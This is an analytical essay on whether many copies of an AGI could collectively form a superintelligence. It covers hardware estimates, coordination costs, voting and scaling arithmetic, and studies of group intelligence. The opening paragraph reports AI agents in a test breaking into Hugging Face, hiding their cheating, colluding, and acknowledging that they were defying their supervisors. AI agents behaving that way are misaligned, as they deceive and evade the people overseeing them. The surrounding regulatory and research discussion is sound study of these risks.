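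Testing could also be dangerous. Axios reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. A regulator can't assume that a test environment will isolate a large group, or trust what it observes there.

These problems are a strong argument against making every legal duty depend on whether a group is superintelligent. A regulator can't safely let a group try to disempower humanity to find out whether it could. But it could set narrower tasks with a known danger, such as breaking into a realistic copy of a power company's network, and compare one instance with groups of 100 and 1,000. If the larger groups did much better, the regulator could require stronger safeguards before the AI company ran more copies. Both definitions of superintelligence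 include the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", which would let the regulator consider what a group could do with better coordinating software, as well as what it did in the test.

Testing small groups would be much cheaper than testing full-sized ones, but the results would support conclusions about a hundred thousand copies only if a group's ability grows fairly predictably with its size.

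## Why would many AGIs add up to a superintelligence?

The argument that a large group of AGIs would outperform every human organisation combines what engineers know about copying software with what everyone knows about teamwork. Most versions go roughly like this:

1. Anyone who has an AGI can copy it cheaply.
2. The copies can run fast and share what they learn.
3. Human organisations do things that no individual can.
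4. AGIs would coordinate at least as well as humans do.
5. So a large enough group of AGIs would exceed any human organisation.

Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

| Claim | What kind of claim it is | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an AGI is cheap | Engineering fact that software can be copied; forecast that running the copies will be cheap | The first AGIs need so much hardware that their owners can run only a few |
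| Copies run fast and share what they learn | Engineering fact for sharing notes; forecast for sharing skills | Copies learn badly from one another's experience |
| Organisations do what individuals can't | Fact about people, but only an analogy for AGIs | Organisations succeed because their members differ, and copies don't |
| AGIs coordinate at least as well as humans | Forecast, based partly on analogy | An AGI matches people at most tasks but is poor at teamwork |
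| A large enough group exceeds any organisation | Conclusion | Adding members stops helping |

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the other four claims. They suggest that a group of AGIs could match an organisation of the same size and with a similar range of abilities. To outperform every organisation by growing, the group would also have to keep improving as it added members, and the argument doesn't guarantee that it would.

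An argument from speed avoids this gap. Suppose 50,000 AGIs can do everything that an organisation of 50,000 experts can, but think ten times as fast. In ten years they would do as much thinking as the organisation does in a century. This argument assumes that the AGIs are as capable as the experts, but not that a larger group is cleverer than a smaller one. Faster thinking helps only with work that doesn't have to wait for something slow, such as a clinical trial.

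The claim about coordination is the hardest to assess. People coordinate by talking, writing, planning and guessing what others are thinking. These are all cognitive tasks, so an AGI that matched humans at them could hold meetings, write specifications and check a colleague's work. Copies that all want the same thing would also avoid some office politics. But an AGI has to match people at most tasks, not all, and teamwork could be one of the exceptions. Human organisations also depend on wages, reputations and the threat of dismissal, and it isn't obvious what would replace these in a group of copies, or whether anything would need to.

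If the argument works, the first superintelligence may well be a group of AGIs. Copying an AGI would be so easy and useful that its owner would probably run many copies from the start, long before anyone had designed a single mind that could do the same work as the group.

### Geniuses and ordinary AGIs

The best-known version of the argument is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his scenario, the developer of a powerful AI can reuse the training hardware to run millions of instances. Each takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would, perhaps with some fine-tuned for particular jobs.

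In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the AIs' motives could be anything from obedient to alien. Their motives matter for coordination as well as safety, since we know something about how people work together but much less about how minds with other motives would.

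In this version of the argument, the group has to add relatively little, because each member is already smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The country would come close to beating the best individual human even if its members never spoke to one another. Aguirre's baseline for superintelligence in *Keep the Future Human* also starts with AGIs that are each far better than the top human expert. He suggests that dealing with a superintelligence would be more like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation than talking to a different mind.

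Genewein and colleagues defend a more ambitious version, because their AGIs are only about as intelligent as the median person. They consider running millions or billions of these AGIs, each sped up by orders of magnitude, and find it "hard to argue that such a leap would not constitute the step change" to superintelligence. They conclude more cautiously that large enough groups would probably be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense", but that nobody yet knows how large the gains would be.

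They also make a rough, low-confidence forecast that AI is more likely either to stall before reaching AGI or to progress fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence than to stop exactly at human level. Several obstacles would have to prove insurmountable for it to stop there, since groups of models might keep improving even if individual models did not.

Whether the group is made up of geniuses or ordinary AGIs makes a practical difference, as Amodei's discussion of biology shows. He estimates that over half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the natural version, which is part of the immune system of bacteria, but they took another 25 years to realize they could repurpose it. Amodei thinks such discoveries could come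 at least ten times as often with many more talented, creative researchers, partly because many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time.

But he also observes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than trying things at random. This is a much stronger reason to want a million copies of a brilliant biologist than a million copies of an average one, who might have overlooked CRISPR too. It's also possible that more people looking at bacteria would have found it sooner whatever their talent, and the history doesn't show which explanation is right.

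### Advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. The last column of the table shows how each might help a group.

| Advantage | What it allows | How it would help a group |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Today's models can take in several books in seconds | Members could read one another's work almost at once |
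| Faster internal processing | More hardware can speed up one line of thought or run many side by side | The group would do more thinking in the same time |
| Larger memory | Models already memorise large parts of the internet | Members would have to look up less and could follow more of the project |
| Independence from particular hardware | An AI can move to another computer, perhaps even while running | The owner could use whatever computers were free |
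| Perfect copying | An owner can copy an AI's memories along with its code | New members would arrive already trained |
| Sharing of experience | AIs can store, exchange and replay records of what happened to them | One member's lesson could reach all the others |

A single AI would also benefit from most of these. Copying makes the group possible and lets it change size very quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many extra people takes years. A company with artificial researchers could increase their number about 20-fold within hours by taking computers off other work, and later stop the extra ones without losing what they had learned.

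Sharing what they learn is less straightforward. AIs can already exchange written notes, as people do. An AI could also train on a recording of another's work, but Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else act may not be enough to learn how to act. For example, one copy might skip a safety check on a chemical because it has seen the result elsewhere. A second copy that learns only from a record of the first copy's actions may conclude that the check is unnecessary. Identical copies could instead pool updates to their weights, and Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* that merging what neural networks have learned can transfer whole sets of skills between them.

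Communicating so easily may also have a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues discuss Lawrence's (2024) argument that people have to form compact, abstract ideas because they think far more than they can say. A machine that can transmit everything has less need for such ideas. If Lawrence is right, a hundred thousand AGIs might exchange enormous amounts of detail without arriving at the simple idea that explains it. Models trained on human writing do pick up human abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough to avoid this problem.

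### How many copies could a developer run?

The hardware that trained a model gives a rough idea of how many copies its developer could run on the first day. By the rules of thumb used earlier, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and running the model takes two. If a developer trains a model with N parameters on D tokens over a time T, then

training compute = 6 × N × D

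operations per second during training = 6 × N × D / T

tokens per second when running the model = (6 × N × D / T) / (2 × N) = 3 × D / T

The model's size, N, cancels out because a larger model takes more compute to run, but its developer also needed proportionally more hardware to train it in the same time.

Suppose the developer trained the model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Then

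3 × 20 trillion / 8.64 million ≈ 7 million tokens per second

If each instance produces 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 140,000 instances.

The calculation leaves out a lot:

- It assumes that the chips work as efficiently when running the model as when training it. They usually spend more time waiting for data when they generate text, which lowers the number.
- It counts only the tokens that the copies write. If each copy also had to read four new tokens for every one it wrote, the hardware could run only 28,000.
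- It ignores the extra computation needed to look back over a long document or conversation.
- It treats the whole of training as one pass over the text. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, in which models often practise on synthetic tasks, have started to match or overtake this one in computation. If those stages doubled the total and the developer still finished in 100 days, the hardware would have to be twice as powerful, and it could run 280,000 copies.

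An AGI might also work quite differently from today's models, so the result is only good to within a factor of ten or so.

The number also depends on how fast each copy has to be. Fifty tokens a second is roughly fifteen times as fast as people talk. At the speed of ordinary speech the same hardware could run about two million copies, which would match Amodei's "millions" but not the speed he gives them. Running two million at 50 tokens a second would take about 14 times as much hardware. (Speech is a crude standard, because people don't do all their thinking in words.)

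### How fast could the number grow?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI could grow about 25-fold a year if current trends continue, while the effective number of human researchers grows by no more than 4% a year. The paper argues that once AIs could collectively do as much cognitive work as humans, growth on this scale would take them far beyond humanity's combined thinking power.

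*The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, a summary of their paper, explains the estimate as growth in the AI population. The cost of running AI has fallen about tenfold a year since 2022, and the hardware used to run it has grown 2.5 times a year, which multiply to 25-fold yearly growth. The paper also gets 25, but by multiplying the 2.5 by a tenfold yearly growth in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. On that reading, some of the growth would come from better AIs instead of more of them. Only the number of copies matters for an argument about AGIs that stay at human level.

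The tenfold fall in cost is probably too high an estimate for this purpose. Genewein and colleagues point out that prices have also fallen because of cheaper hardware and competition between companies. A company can lower its prices by accepting a smaller profit, but this doesn't let it run more copies.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relies on an estimate of how quickly the computation needed for a given score on a set of graduate-level science questions has fallen. The estimate is inferred from the prices of openly available models and is meant to exclude improvements in hardware. It puts the fall at 1.17 log points a year, which means that the same amount of computation can do about 3.2 times as much each year as the year before. Because this figure comes from a few models over a short period, the paper averages it with three estimates based on training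 and uses 0.92 log points, or about 2.5 times a year.

The table starts from 140,000 instances and assumes in each case that the hardware for running them grows 2.5 times a year.

| Yearly gain from cheaper or more efficient running | Yearly growth in instances | Instances after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate | 25 times | About 2.2 billion |
| 3.2 times, from the science questions | 8 times | About 70 million |
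| 2.5 times, from the pooled estimates | 6.3 times | About 35 million |

At the highest rate, instances would outnumber people in under three and a half years, and at the lowest in about six. The difference matters a great deal to a government that has to prepare, but less to the argument, because even 35 million instances is far more than the number of people any company employs. A bigger uncertainty is whether the computers would be available, because developers may prefer to use them for AI research or for large simulations that generate training data.

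### Central direction and markets

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways a group this large could coordinate. Under central direction, one AGI or a small team collects information, makes a plan and tells the others what to do. In a market, each AGI uses prices to decide what to do.

People struggle to direct an organisation centrally because they communicate slowly. If every manager supervises ten people, an organisation of 100,000 workers needs five layers of management, and the managers at each layer have to shorten what they pass up. If every worker instead sent the chief executive a 100-word report each day, a person reading around the clock would need about four weeks to read one day's ten million words. An AI that can read several books in seconds could read them all in minutes. It could then notice that two teams were doing the same experiment and reassign one of them without consulting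 the managers in between.

A director that reads all the reports may still judge them badly. If it picked the wrong explanation of a disease, a hundred thousand copies might spend a month designing drugs based on it. The director could tell a tenth of them to pursue alternatives, but it would choose those alternatives with the same judgement it used to pick the wrong explanation.

A market can coordinate the copies without a director, and nobody has to know what all the teams are planning. Suppose the copies share 20 laboratory robots, and each team has a budget to bid for time on them. A team with a promising experiment bids more, which raises the price, so teams with less to gain use simulations instead. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AGIs could use auctions, prices and automatic methods for assigning credit for results. They think such a system could find solutions that no participant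 understood, much as financial markets already do.

Prices are informative mainly because buyers and sellers know different things. Copies with the same training and the same notes would tend to overvalue the same experiment, so bidding might reveal little more than asking one of them. Markets therefore seem better suited to a varied group of AGIs, and central direction to a group of copies. A company could use both, as firms do now when they manage their own staff and buy from outside suppliers. Genewein and colleagues think that which system arises in which situation, and how people can influence that, matters more than which system wins in general.

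Either system would work better if the AGIs could specialise like the members of human organisations. Genewein and colleagues write that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food. Today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, because their "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions. If AGIs could specialise as deeply as people do, the gains might compound. Specialists would need less computation for each job, the computation saved could run more copies, and a larger group could support narrower specialities. It is not yet known whether nearly identical copies can benefit in this way.

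### Which tasks could a group do?

Genewein and colleagues think the main question may be which kinds of task groups of AGIs can become superhuman at through scale, rather than whether they can do so at all. They don't know whether it will be a fairly narrow set of tasks or most of the work in fields such as research and development. A group that excelled only at the narrow set would not meet their definition of superintelligence.

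More thinking would help little with some problems. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are also chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. These limits apply to human organisations too, so they don't prevent a group of AGIs from doing better than people, but they do reduce how much better it could do.

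Tasks that require good judgement about where to look are a more serious problem for the argument. In a puzzle with 30 possible moves at every step, 100,000 copies that tried everything could look only about three steps further ahead than one copy. Strong chess programs succeed because they ignore most possible moves, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most breakthroughs of this kind to more efficient search rather than more search. More copies would help much only if working together also made them better at choosing what to ignore.

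Genewein and colleagues also leave open whether the same computing power would achieve more if it were used to run extra copies or to build one larger model. The answer may differ from task to task. If the larger model did better on a task, the owner of the computing power would have little reason to assemble the group, even if the group could also do it.

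## How does a group's ability grow with its size?

Adding members can make a group of AGIs more capable than every human organisation only if the group's ability keeps rising as it grows. Whether it does depends on the task. A hundred thousand copies of an AGI can read a hundred thousand contracts in the time one copy takes to read one, but they can't finish a phone call any sooner than one copy can.

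In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how the members' contributions combine. In four of his task types they combine by a simple rule, and in a fifth the group chooses how to combine them. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies his scheme to groups of AI models.

| Kind of task | What decides the group's result | Example |
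|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of what members do | Reading a pile of contracts |
| Disjunctive | The best member | Finding a proof |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member | Writing a program in which every part must work |
| Compensatory | The average of the members | Estimating next year's sales |

Most real jobs combine tasks where one success is enough with tasks where every step must succeed. A team designing a drug needs to find only one good molecule, but every stage of turning it into a medicine has to succeed.

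Additive tasks suit large groups best. If one copy reads 50 contracts an hour, 100,000 copies can read up to five million. They may read fewer, because groups often lose some of their potential when working together, according to *Task performance*, a set of university lecture notes. Adding copies also doesn't improve how well each contract is read.

### Many attempts at one problem

On a disjunctive task, every extra member is another chance of success. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

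chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and another 300 raise it to 99.8%. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, 100,000 copies trying once each have less than a 10% chance of at least one success, and reaching 95% would take about three million attempts.

A group can use one member's success only if somebody can recognise it. This is easier for a formal proof, which a computer can check line by line, than for a ten-year business plan, which nobody can check that way. Majority voting can fail to pick out a correct answer even when one member has found it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of its questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less often than the best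 single model at 90.5%.

A group that makes more attempts also needs a more accurate way to check them. Suppose a test wrongly passes one failure in a hundred. Of 300 attempts at p = 1%, about three succeed and the test wrongly passes about three failures, so half of the accepted answers are wrong. If p is one in a million, three million attempts would produce about three right answers, and the test would also accept some 30,000 wrong ones.

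If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is zero, more attempts don't help. An average success rate can hide this. A model that solves 1% of hard problems may have a 1% chance on each, in which case 300 attempts per problem will solve nearly all of them. Or it may solve one problem in a hundred every time and never solve the rest, in which case 300 attempts do no better than a single attempt.

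On conjunctive tasks the same arithmetic works against the group. If a program has 300 parts, each written by a different copy with a 99% chance of getting it right, the chance that the whole program works is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Having three copies write each part raises this to 99.97%, if their failures are independent and a test can identify a working version. Human teams can also give their weaker members the easier parts. Identical copies have no weakest member, but if they are all bad at the same part, no other copy can do it better.

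### Voting and shared errors

When nobody can check the answers, a group can vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result in 1785. For an odd number n of independent voters facing a yes-or-no question, each right with probability p,

chance that the majority is right = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With p = 0.6, a majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98%. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time. Adding voters makes the group more likely to give the answer its members lean towards, even when that answer is wrong.

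The voters also have to make their mistakes independently. Let r be the correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Then

effective number of independent voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

As n grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about 9.9 independent ones, and a hundred thousand to slightly less than ten.

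The effective number measures how steady the vote share is, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that, in a very large group, the chance that the majority is wrong equals the chance of meeting a question that each member is more likely to get wrong than right.

Suppose a model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Each copy has a 90% chance of being right on six questions out of ten, and only a 15% chance on the other four, which contain some misleading detail. A vote of a hundred thousand copies will almost always get the six right and the four wrong, so it also scores 60%. By the formula that Fortuna and Bertalanič use for samples from one model, r is about 0.56, so the hundred thousand copies are equivalent to fewer than two independent voters.

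This is why copies of one model are the hard case. Developers usually add some randomness when a model generates text, so copies give different answers, and voting cancels out that randomness. But voting can't correct a misconception that all the copies learned from the same data, because the same questions mislead them even when they work separately.

Averages have the same problem. If every member's estimate contains a shared error b, plus an independent error whose typical size is σ (sigma), then

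expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²/n

If b and σ are both 10, one member's estimate is typically off by about 14. The average of a hundred members' estimates is off by about 10, and so is the average of a hundred thousand.

Measurements on current models suggest that the limit is low. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough numerical estimates from one small model are typically worth about 1.1 independent ones, and 30 from different models are worth about 1.65. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. AGIs might make fewer mistakes than these models, but that alone wouldn't make the remaining mistakes independent.

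A group can do better than a majority vote by examining the reasoning behind its members' answers, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues. If one copy in a thousand spots the misleading detail and explains it, and the others recognise that the explanation is right, the task becomes disjunctive again. This requires the copies to be better at recognising a good argument than at thinking of one, as people often are.

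### Steps that have to wait

Some work has to happen in order. If a fraction s of a job can't be divided, and n workers share the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point about processors in 1967. If s is 5%, 19 workers finish ten times as fast as one, and 100 workers finish about 17 times as fast. However many workers there are, they can't finish 20 times as fast as one. A job that takes one copy a hundred days will take a hundred thousand copies slightly more than five days.

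The law assumes that the job stays the same size. A company with more copies might instead design a thousand drugs at once. Almost all of that larger job could run in parallel, but each drug would still take at least five days.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, applies similar reasoning to research. He imagines a robot factory that wants to make robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, since many of the computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones.

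The indivisible share can shrink. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and counts software that coordinates teams of AI agents among them. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new instances can start with everything the others know. But he thinks this would raise the ceiling without removing it. Raising it further would itself take research.

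### The cost of keeping in touch

In a group of n members, the number of pairs that might need to talk is

n × (n − 1) / 2

A group of ten has 45 pairs of members, a group of a thousand has about half a million, and a group of a hundred thousand has about five billion. Doubling the size of a large group roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Even though AGIs communicate quickly, the time they spend talking to each other still limits the useful size of a group. Suppose each copy has to spend one second a day with every other copy. Since a day has 86,400 seconds, a group of n copies has n × (86,400 − (n − 1)) seconds left for work. This total peaks at about 43,000 members, when each copy spends half the day talking. Beyond that, each new member takes more working time from the others than it contributes. In a group of 100,000, each copy's daily conversations would take more than 24 hours.

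A hierarchy avoids most of these conversations. If every manager supervises ten others, 100,000 workers need only 111,110 links between managers and subordinates, instead of five billion. But a message between two workers in distant departments may have to go up five levels and down five. If each step preserves 90% of the important information, only 35% of it reaches the recipient.

AGIs could work with fewer layers because, as Genewein and colleagues note, they communicate faster. If an AGI manager could supervise a thousand copies, two layers would be enough and the longest route would be four steps. With the same assumption as before, 66% of the message would survive that route.

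The copies could also write everything in one shared record. That would replace five billion channels with a hundred thousand, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of reading. If every copy wrote 1,000 words a day and read everyone else's, each would have to read 100 million words a day, and the group's total reading would still grow with the square of its size. Someone would have to decide what each copy can safely ignore. It seems best to divide the work so that most copies rarely need to know what most others are doing, but that is possible only for some projects.

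### Research effort and λ

Economists often summarise how research speeds up with the number of researchers, N, in one formula:

rate of progress = constant × N^λ

λ (lambda) would be 1 if doubling the researchers doubled the rate of progress, and 0 if extra researchers made no difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls it the "stepping-on-toes parameter", because at values below 1 researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers makes progress ten times as fast, and doubling the pace takes four times as many people.

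| λ | Progress with 100 times as many researchers | Progress with 100,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times as fast | 100,000 times as fast |
| 0.6 | 16 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 316 times |
| 0.4 | 6 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 10 times |

The choice of λ therefore makes an enormous difference for a group of a hundred thousand. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Other forecasters have preferred 0.4 or 0.7, and some take 0.2 seriously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate for the whole economy from 1930 to 2015 that assumes no duplication, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1.

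None of these numbers rests on much evidence. One way to judge them is to ask how fast a single researcher would have to think to replace a thousand average ones. The researcher would have to think 16 times faster than normal if λ is 0.4, and 63 times faster if it is 0.6. Sixteen seems low to some people who know how AI laboratories work, but that judgment relies on intuition.

History is hard to use as evidence of how a group's ability grows with its size, because the number of researchers grew while the easy ideas ran out, leaving ones that were harder to find. If ten times as many researchers produce only twice the progress, they may be duplicating work, or the problems may have become five times as hard.

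Estimates for AI research have further problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of the returns to research effort come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. One of those estimates measures research labour by counting the people who wrote papers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. With the problem and deadline held constant, the results would show more directly how much the extra agents duplicated one another's work.

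Even a well-measured λ might not apply to very large groups. N^λ has no upper limit if λ is above zero, which implies that enough researchers could double the robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell finds this implausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version in which progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, as it might if they divided up the easily divided tasks first. Going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 would then make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, compared with 10 times as fast if λ = 0.5.

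The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

### Does diversity beat ability?

If shared errors limit a group, adding a different member should help more than adding another copy of an existing one. Hong and Page (2004) made the stronger claim that "diversity trumps ability" in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, and offered a mathematical theorem in support.

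In their model, each problem solver starts from some solution, looks for better ones by its own method, and stops when it can't find any. A group passes the solution around until every member is stuck. The theorem assumes that:

- no solver ever makes a solution worse;
- no solver can reach the best solution from every starting point;
- whenever a solution is not the best one, some solver in the population can improve it;
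- one solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page then compare two groups of equal size, one drawn at random from the population and the other made up of the best individuals in a separate, larger random draw. They conclude that the random group does better for some sizes of the group and the larger draw.

An example adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows why. Four designs, A, B, C and D, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Ann can improve A to B and C to D, but sees no way to improve B. Bob can only improve B to C. Averaged over the four starting points, Ann ends with 0.75 and Bob with 0.69, so Ann is the better solver. But a team of Anns that starts from A will stop at B, however many Anns it has. Ann and Bob together can go from A to B, then to C, then to D.

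Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which 2,000 points on a circle had random values between 0 and 100, and each solver searched for high values using its own list of three step lengths. With steps of up to 20, the ten best solvers working together averaged 93.5, and ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 96.1.

The mathematician Thompson objected to almost all of this in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. She showed that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated, because a group can go back and forth between two solutions of equal value without making progress. They needed to assume that no two solutions have the same value. With that correction, she argued, the theorem does little more than repeat its assumptions. It assumes that the whole population always finds the best solution and that the best solver sometimes fails, and copies of a solver do no better together than one alone.

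The group sizes matter too. Thompson imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die, and selects them by throwing it. A random group chosen by fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. In 10,000 throws the best solver will turn up more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of it. The random group wins because it contains the best solver and the other five as well. An employer can't hire this way, because there aren't unlimited copies of each applicant.

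Thompson also reran the simulation and confirmed that random groups beat the best individuals. But she found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random group. She attributed the random groups' success to randomness itself, which is known to improve many algorithms.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* replies that her criticisms are "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to whether the theorem is valid, though it values her discussion of randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the original interpretation and argues that people need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. That seems a fair point about the simulation, whose measure compares lists position by position. A solver with steps of 5, 6 and 9 counts as completely different from one with steps of 9, 5 and 6, although both use the same three steps. A group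 can therefore score very highly without having many different steps to try.

Romaniega sides with Thompson and adds that, under these assumptions, a million Einsteins are no better than one. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. Mayo-Wilson draws the modest lesson, which seems safe, that choosing the best individuals is not by definition the right way to build a team.

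The objection about hiring is weaker for AGIs, because their owner can make unlimited copies. But the assumption that copies add nothing is less realistic for AGIs than for simple algorithms. Ten AGIs painting a house would agree on who paints which wall. One copy could continue where another stopped, or try something the other had not. The theorem can't show that a hundred thousand copies are worth only one, but it does illustrate what happens if they all get stuck in the same place.

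*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* suggests that random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when a problem has many dead ends that look like solutions and many possible ways to search. Much scientific research probably fits that description. Trammell thinks Einstein and Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster together than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He also expects that developers will eventually be able to train AI teams that are more varied than human ones, so the lack of variety among today's copies need not be permanent.

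### More copies or faster ones

An owner with more computing power may be able to run each copy faster instead of running more copies. This avoids several of the losses above, because a single fast copy doesn't have to coordinate with others, wait for them to finish or risk duplicating their work.

Forethought estimates that, with λ at 0.6, having 30 times as many AI researchers would make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while making the same researchers think 30 times as fast would make it 5.5 times as fast. Both figures assume that thinking accounts for half of the progress and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest. If thinking accounted for all of it, the figures would be about 8 and 30.

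| Task | What more copies do | What faster copies do |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate jobs | Raise output almost in proportion | Raise output in proportion |
| One problem with a checkable answer | Help if each attempt has some chance | Help, especially if a solution takes long thought |
| A judgement that nobody can check | Help until shared errors dominate | Help only if longer thought corrects those errors |
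| A long chain of reasoning | Hardly help | Help in proportion |
| Research in many directions | Help less than in proportion | Help more, until experiments hold them up |
| A single slow physical process | Don't help | Don't help |

The difference between adding copies and speeding one up is greatest for a long chain of reasoning. If a proof needs a thousand steps, and each step takes an hour of thought and depends on the one before, a single copy will need about six weeks. So will a hundred thousand copies at the same speed, but one copy that thinks a hundred times as fast will finish in ten hours.

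## What do human groups show?

The case for a superintelligent group of AGIs starts from the fact that human organisations do things that no individual can. But an organisation's success doesn't show that able members are enough to make an able group, or that a larger group would think better. Psychologists have directly tested the link between members' ability and the group's, mostly with small teams doing short tasks. Evidence about large groups comes from less controlled sources, such as a chess game on the internet and the history of science.

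### Do clever people make clever groups?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks. Groups that were good at one task tended to be good at the others. A single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, which is typical of intelligence tests for individuals. Woolley and her colleagues called this factor collective intelligence, or c.

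They then checked what c could predict. In the first study, c had a correlation of 0.52 with how well a group later played checkers against a computer, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the members' average intelligence the figure was only 0.18. (With 40 groups, a correlation has to be above about 0.3 to stand out from chance, so this doesn't show that intelligence was irrelevant.)

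Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the most intelligent member's. It was more closely related to how members behaved. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower, and groups whose members were good at reading emotions scored higher. Groups with more women also scored higher, apparently because the women were better at reading emotions.

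Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these results. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies covering 1,359 groups. Woolley and her co-authors had found c again in every attempt, but every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least in part. Barlow and Dennis, for example, tested 86 groups online, and only half of the correlations between tasks were positive. Bates and Gupta did find a single factor, but they thought it only reflected the intelligence of the individual members. Rowe and his co-authors also estimate that about 80% of the studies were too small to detect the correlations reliably.

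The table gives several estimates of how well the members' average intelligence predicts what a group can do.

| Estimate | What it predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues, both studies | The group's c | 0.15 |
| Rowe and colleagues, samples from Woolley and her co-authors | The group's c | 0.10 |
| Rowe and colleagues, independent samples | The group's c | 0.32 |
| Rowe and colleagues, five samples combined | A separate group task | 0.06 |
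| Earlier meta-analyses that Rowe and colleagues cite | Group performance in general | 0.28 |

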